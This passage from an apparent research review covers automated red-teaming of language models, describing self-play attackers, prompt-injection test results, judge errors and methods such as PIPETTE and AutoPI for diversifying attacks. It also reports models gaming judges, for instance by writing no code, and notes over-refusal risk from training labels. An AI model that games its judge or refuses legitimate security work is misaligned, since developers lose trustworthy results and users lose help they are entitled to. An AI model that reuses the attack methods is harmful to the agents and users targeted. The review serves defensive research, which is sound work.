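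The results can still be trustworthy. OpenAI published some unflattering ones, including the lack of progress on multi-turn attempts to obtain harmful help. It also tested the model without the additional safeguards in its products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. The main concern is that a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may be much better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting other attackers.

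The Astra card includes an outside test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its own prompt-injection competitions earlier in 2026. The scenarios involved coding, tool use and computer use. Over 15 tries per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

This is a clear improvement on attacks that OpenAI did not write, and it is probably the best evidence that the gains are not limited to GPT-Red. But failures fell to about a third of their former level, whereas failures against GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth. The two tests count differently, since OpenAI averages over single tries. Even so, if repeated tries at a scenario are independent, an average failure rate of 0.21% could lead to at most this many successes over 15 tries:

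1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

Gray Swan's 8.5% is well above that limit, so the counting method cannot explain the difference. Gray Swan's scenarios may have been harder, and its staff chose the attacks. Still, a fixed attack set from another source exposed weaknesses in Astra at a higher rate than the attacker agent OpenAI had used to strengthen its models. Developers who rely on self-play also need tests from other sources.

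OpenAI has started to test how its models handle malicious requests from attackers that weren't used in training. In one evaluation of Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data. In another, the attackers adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in both. This suggests that its resistance extends to new attackers, although OpenAI built these attackers too.

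Wallace and colleagues hope for a self-reinforcing cycle in which each new model is a better opponent for the next attacker. But the formula for stale attacks also applies to the attacker, which learns nothing if every attack fails, because every attempt earns the same reward. Astra resists 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, so an attacker of the same strength would learn very little from it. The attacker can still sometimes succeed against older models in the pool, but this may not teach it how to beat the newest one. To keep the cycle going, OpenAI will need to start from stronger attackers, allow them more queries or find environments in which its models still fail.

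## Judges, false labels and the variety of attacks

Every method that trains on an attacker's successes relies on a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. The judge's mistakes become part of the training data, and systematic mistakes do the most harm because the model learns to exploit them. PurpCode, for example, learned that writing no code counted as secure. The value of the data also depends on how much the attacks differ, since a thousand copies of the same attack add little even if all of them are labeled correctly.

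### What each kind of judge can see

| Judge | What it can assess | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | Known flaw patterns in the code | Flaws without a rule, and the user's intent | Too slow for some live attacks |
| Language model | Code, conversation and apparent intent | Small differences between flawed and repaired code | A model call for each verdict |
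| Human expert | Intent that emerges over several messages | Obscure threats and details of long programs | Time and pay |
| Sandboxed execution | What the program or agent actually did | Any behavior the tests do not look for | Writing tests and containing harmful code |

Analyzers are usually the cheap option, but Xu and colleagues found CodeGuru too expensive to run after every reply in a live attack, so they trained a small model to imitate it. Human judgment costs the most, and Sahai and colleagues limited each tournament pairing to 200 conversations partly because of the time and expense of expert labeling.

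Execution gives the strongest evidence when the harm leaves a visible trace, such as the missing file in RedCodeAgent's sandbox. It is less conclusive for secure programming, since a program that handles one hostile input safely may fail on another. Relying on execution also limits the tasks a developer can use. Sahai and colleagues tested usefulness by having language models write several solutions and sets of test cases for each problem, dropping those that failed to run, and having a person check the rest. This worked for single functions, but they used a model judge for programs that contact a server or a database. For safety, they ran code only from harmless tasks and only in a sandbox, so execution was not used to decide who won a conversation.

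None of these studies ran all four kinds of judge on the same code, so the judges cannot be ranked by accuracy. But in the published figures for single judges, accuracy depends heavily on who wrote the code.

### How accurate ASTRA's judge was

The small judge in *ASTRA* has about eight billion parameters and, in use, receives only the code. Xu and colleagues trained it using flaws that CodeGuru had found. For each one, they asked Claude to explain where untrusted data enters the program, where it reaches a sensitive operation, and whether any check in between is good enough. They first trained the judge to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the format, reaching the right verdict and reasoning as Claude had.

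Xu and colleagues tested this judge and a simpler classifier, which gives a verdict without reasoning, on code from three defended models. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the judge flags.

| Source of the code | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall | Reasoning judge: precision | Reasoning judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
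| Model with a filter | 93% | 42% | 90% | 73% |
| Circuit-breaker model | 65% | 54% | 61% | 89% |
| Model trained to reason about safety | 12% | 22% | 20% | 78% |

Nine of ten of the judge's alarms were correct for the filtered model, but only one of five was correct for the reasoning-trained model. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the defenses work. A filter blocks some replies and leaves the rest unchanged, so the remaining code resembles the code the judge learned from. The reasoning-trained model instead repairs its own code, often with a small change.

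Such repairs are hard to assess because a check can be relevant but insufficient. Xu and colleagues describe a web program that checks where an uploaded file will be stored, which prevents one kind of attack, but not what type of file it is, which leaves another open. To judge the program correctly, a model has to work out exactly what the check prevents. A judge that mostly recognizes risky operations will still label the code vulnerable after the defender has added the right check.

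Precision also falls when real flaws are rare, because false alarms then make up more of the flaws the judge reports, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Suppose 30% of the filtered model's programs were vulnerable and 15% of the reasoning-trained model's. If the judge made errors at the same rates on both, its precision would fall from 90% to about 79%. It would fall to 20% only if about 1% of the reasoning-trained model's programs were vulnerable. The judge must therefore have been much worse at reading the repaired code, unless that code contained almost no real flaws.

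Xu and colleagues do not say who labeled the test programs. If CodeGuru did, the figures measure how well the judge agrees with an analyzer that itself makes mistakes.

### What false labels do to results and training

A judge's errors distort the attack success rate by an amount that follows directly from the two measures:

reported attack success rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

If attackers actually succeeded 10% of the time against each of the three models, the reasoning judge, with the precision and recall in the table, would report success rates of about 8% for the filtered model, 15% for the circuit breaker and 39% for the reasoning-trained model. Three equally safe models would appear to differ almost fivefold, and the reasoning-trained model, which had learned to repair its code, would look by far the worst.

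False labels have a more serious effect on training data. If a developer collected 1,000 flagged programs from the reasoning-trained model, about 800 of them would be secure. In preference training, each of these would be the rejected example, so the model would become less likely to write code that was already correct. In reinforcement learning, a secure program would receive the reward meant for a vulnerable one. The model might then learn to avoid the task or to add useless checks until the judge stopped flagging its code.

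The problem is likely to grow as the defender improves. Precision falls because real failures become rarer and the remaining ones become harder to distinguish from good repairs. Data from later rounds of training may therefore contain the highest share of false labels, when the developer has the fewest real failures to learn from.

A second check can remove many of these errors. In a batch of 1,000 programs with 100 real flaws, the judge would flag about 390 programs, including 78 of the flawed ones. The developer could then run a slower analyzer or a set of security tests on those 390 instead of all 1,000. This would not catch the 22 flaws that the judge missed, and if the second check is the analyzer that the judge was trained to imitate, the two will probably make some of the same mistakes. Tests that run the code are more independent, but someone has to write them.

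### When any code counts as a failure

Amazon's tournament counted any Python code given in reply to a malicious request as a failure by the defender. This rule measures whether the defender went along with the attacker's intent, not how dangerous the code was, so a request for help with a cyberattack could count as successful even if the code didn't work.

Under the guidelines that Sahai and colleagues gave the experts, judgments depend heavily on the user's intent. A request for a program that records keystrokes is harmless if the user wants to control a game, but malicious if the aim is to record people without their knowledge. The defender has not failed if the attacker reveals a harmful purpose only after the defender has written the code.

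The rule probably makes the experts' labels more consistent, although Sahai and colleagues do not report how often the three experts agreed. But it makes no exception for security testing, so a model trained on these labels would learn to refuse professional testers, who request such programs for their work. A developer who reuses the data needs to know which rule produced each label, because a refusal that scores well in a tournament can be over-refusal in a product for security staff.

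### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that is rewarded for each success earns no extra reward for finding a second method once the first one works. Reinforcement learning makes it try similar attacks more often, and their success narrows the range of attacks further, as happened with early versions of GPT-Red against a single defender.

Developers often try to prevent repetition by rewarding attacks whose text differs from earlier ones. But a reworded attack can then count as a new one, as it could with the tournament's BLEU scores. A con artist who poses as a bank employee can change the name, the bank and the amount in every call while using the same trick. Those details make up much of the text, so a comparison of wording treats each call as new. Sahai and colleagues note that measures based on meaning may have the opposite weakness, scoring two attacks as similar because both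 concern the same security topic, even if the attacks work differently.

Another problem is that the tournament's diversity score was an average over all pairs of successful conversations. Suppose an attacker has ten completely different attacks and uses each one ten times. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs match, so a perfect similarity measure would still give a diversity score of about 91 out of 100. The high scores in the tournaments could therefore have been achieved with a good deal of repetition.

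Two studies from November 2026 try to count attack methods rather than wordings. Both cover prompt injection against tool-using agents in general, not only code models. Both use a program to check whether the agent carried out the planted task, so false successes should be less of a problem than in ASTRA.

### How PIPETTE rewards new strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on RETA, first tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. The researchers ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 training tasks and then trained defenders on each one's successes. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Yet the most successful of three new attacks worked 47.5% of the time against the defender trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared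 with 27.5% against the one trained the same way on RL-Hammer's.

PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons. But the test had only 40 cases. The largest gap was eight cases, and the other three were one or two. These results show that a higher success rate does not guarantee better data, but they do not show that it usually makes the data worse.

He et al. suspected that both attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, were reusing a few strategies, even though both already had some protection against this. PISmith rewards less predictable text, but reduces that reward once attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding different wording or meaning, but reported that their attacker earned these rewards through superficial edits.

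PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for attacks that its earlier successes do not explain:

1. A small language model describes how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. An algorithm reduces these descriptions to 32 recurring strategies, chosen so that a combination of a few can approximate each description.
3. When a new attack succeeds, a larger model compares it with the most relevant strategies and grades from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it.
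4. The system converts the grade to a score between 0 and 1 and calculates the reward.

coverage reward = 1 − explained score, if the attack succeeds; otherwise 0

A successful attack that the known strategies explain completely earns no coverage reward, while one that they explain halfway earns 0.5. Failed attacks earn nothing, however strange their text. The system rebuilds the list of known strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the older ones in it. Otherwise the attacker could keep earning the reward by repeating one new strategy or returning to an old one that was no longer on the list.

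To compare the variety of the attacks, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate set of published attacks. RL-Hammer's scores leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or declined. PIPETTE's scores rose to about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models, respectively.

### Whether variety made the defender safer

He and colleagues then trained defenders on all three collections with the same two methods. The table gives the highest success rate among the three new attacks, two of which adapt to the agent's behavior.

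| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's data produced the most resistant defender every time and, in most cases, reduced usefulness less than the other two collections did. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, Llama completed 29.9% of ordinary tasks with PIPETTE's data and 15.5% and 16.5% with the others, down from 40.2% before training. A different training method, which also scores individual words of the agent's reasoning, avoided this loss, but that improvement came from the method rather than the attacks.

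This is good evidence that the source of the attacks matters, since the defenders, training methods and tests were the same, but weaker evidence that variety was the reason. PIPETTE also supplied the most attacks, 8,299 for Qwen compared with PISmith's 7,132 and RL-Hammer's 4,282. Quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because PISmith's collection did so badly compared with RL-Hammer's smaller one. But PIPETTE also succeeded on more of the training tasks, especially with Llama, where it succeeded on 41% and the others on 25% to 27%. The defenders trained on its attacks may have benefited from seeing attacks in more situations. He and colleagues report no run of the same attacker without the coverage reward, which would have separated these effects.

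Simple attacks had also already worked against the undefended Qwen model in all 40 test cases, so the rates do not describe typical use. The measure of variety depends on a model judge that nobody has checked against human ratings. He and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown that a lack of variety was the only cause of the weaker defenders.

### How AutoPI counts techniques

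PIPETTE builds its list of strategies from the attacks it finds, so the list differs between runs. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead uses a fixed catalog, PIAtlas, which sorts prompt injections by how their text is constructed. The version it uses has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 subtypes. Coverage is the share of these with at least one successful attack, so different attackers can be compared on the same scale.

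AutoPI uses the catalog to guide its search as well. It tries one prepared attack, then writes one for each of the 132 subtypes, and rewrites each failure up to three times with advice from a model judge:

maximum attempts per scenario = 1 + 132 × (1 + 3) = 529

AutoPI normally stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with other attackers on about 950 scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B. They also tested a version that skips the catalog and only rewrites the prepared attack.

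| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, full catalog | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The success rates are for roughly equal computing budgets, but the technique counts for the two rival attackers come from longer runs. Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded about twice as often as the full version of AutoPI but with far fewer techniques. One technique appeared in more than 99% of its successes. The two versions of AutoPI make a fairer comparison because they use the same models and search software. The version that works through the catalog found 11 more techniques, but its success rate was 25 percentage points lower.

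The count of 31 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a technique counts after a single success. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On scenarios that the prepared attack could not break, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner grew to about five techniques.

AutoPI also has an advantage because it is scored on the catalog it searches. To test for this, Damianakis and Psounis measured how much the attacks differed in meaning, without using the catalog. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one measure and beat it on another. On the harder scenarios, AutoPI led on both. So AutoPI's greater variety seems real, at least where the easy attack fails.

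The technique labels came from a model judge too. Three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each attack, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed on it. On 64 attacks used to set up the process, about 89% of the subtype labels from a single call were correct, and a single call found 87% of the labels it should have. One of the two researchers had settled the disputed labels. The provider's safety filter blocked some requests, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count and may have slightly understated their coverage.

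Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so they showed how to find varied attacks but not whether such attacks make better training data. They cite an experiment from the RETA study that suggests variety matters. When RETA's developers added attacks clustered around two templates to the training data, the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, so the added data may have made the defender slightly worse.

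### Variety in attacks on code models

Neither study reports separate results for coding agents, although PIPETTE's training tasks include some on GitHub and a smaller benchmark used to test AutoPI has 15 coding scenarios. Both studies' measures also apply only to planted instructions. When a model writes insecure code for an ordinary user, there may be no trick to classify, and the variety that matters is that of the flaws and the tasks that produce them.

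The CWE catalog provides existing categories for counting flaws. In Amazon's third tournament, Sahai and colleagues found 38 types of vulnerability, but resource leaks and command injection accounted for 57% of the findings among the ten most common types. The tournament's diversity scores did not show this concentration. Counting flaws by CWE type would have revealed it, but would miss differences in coding context, which mattered more than the type of flaw in ASTRA's search.
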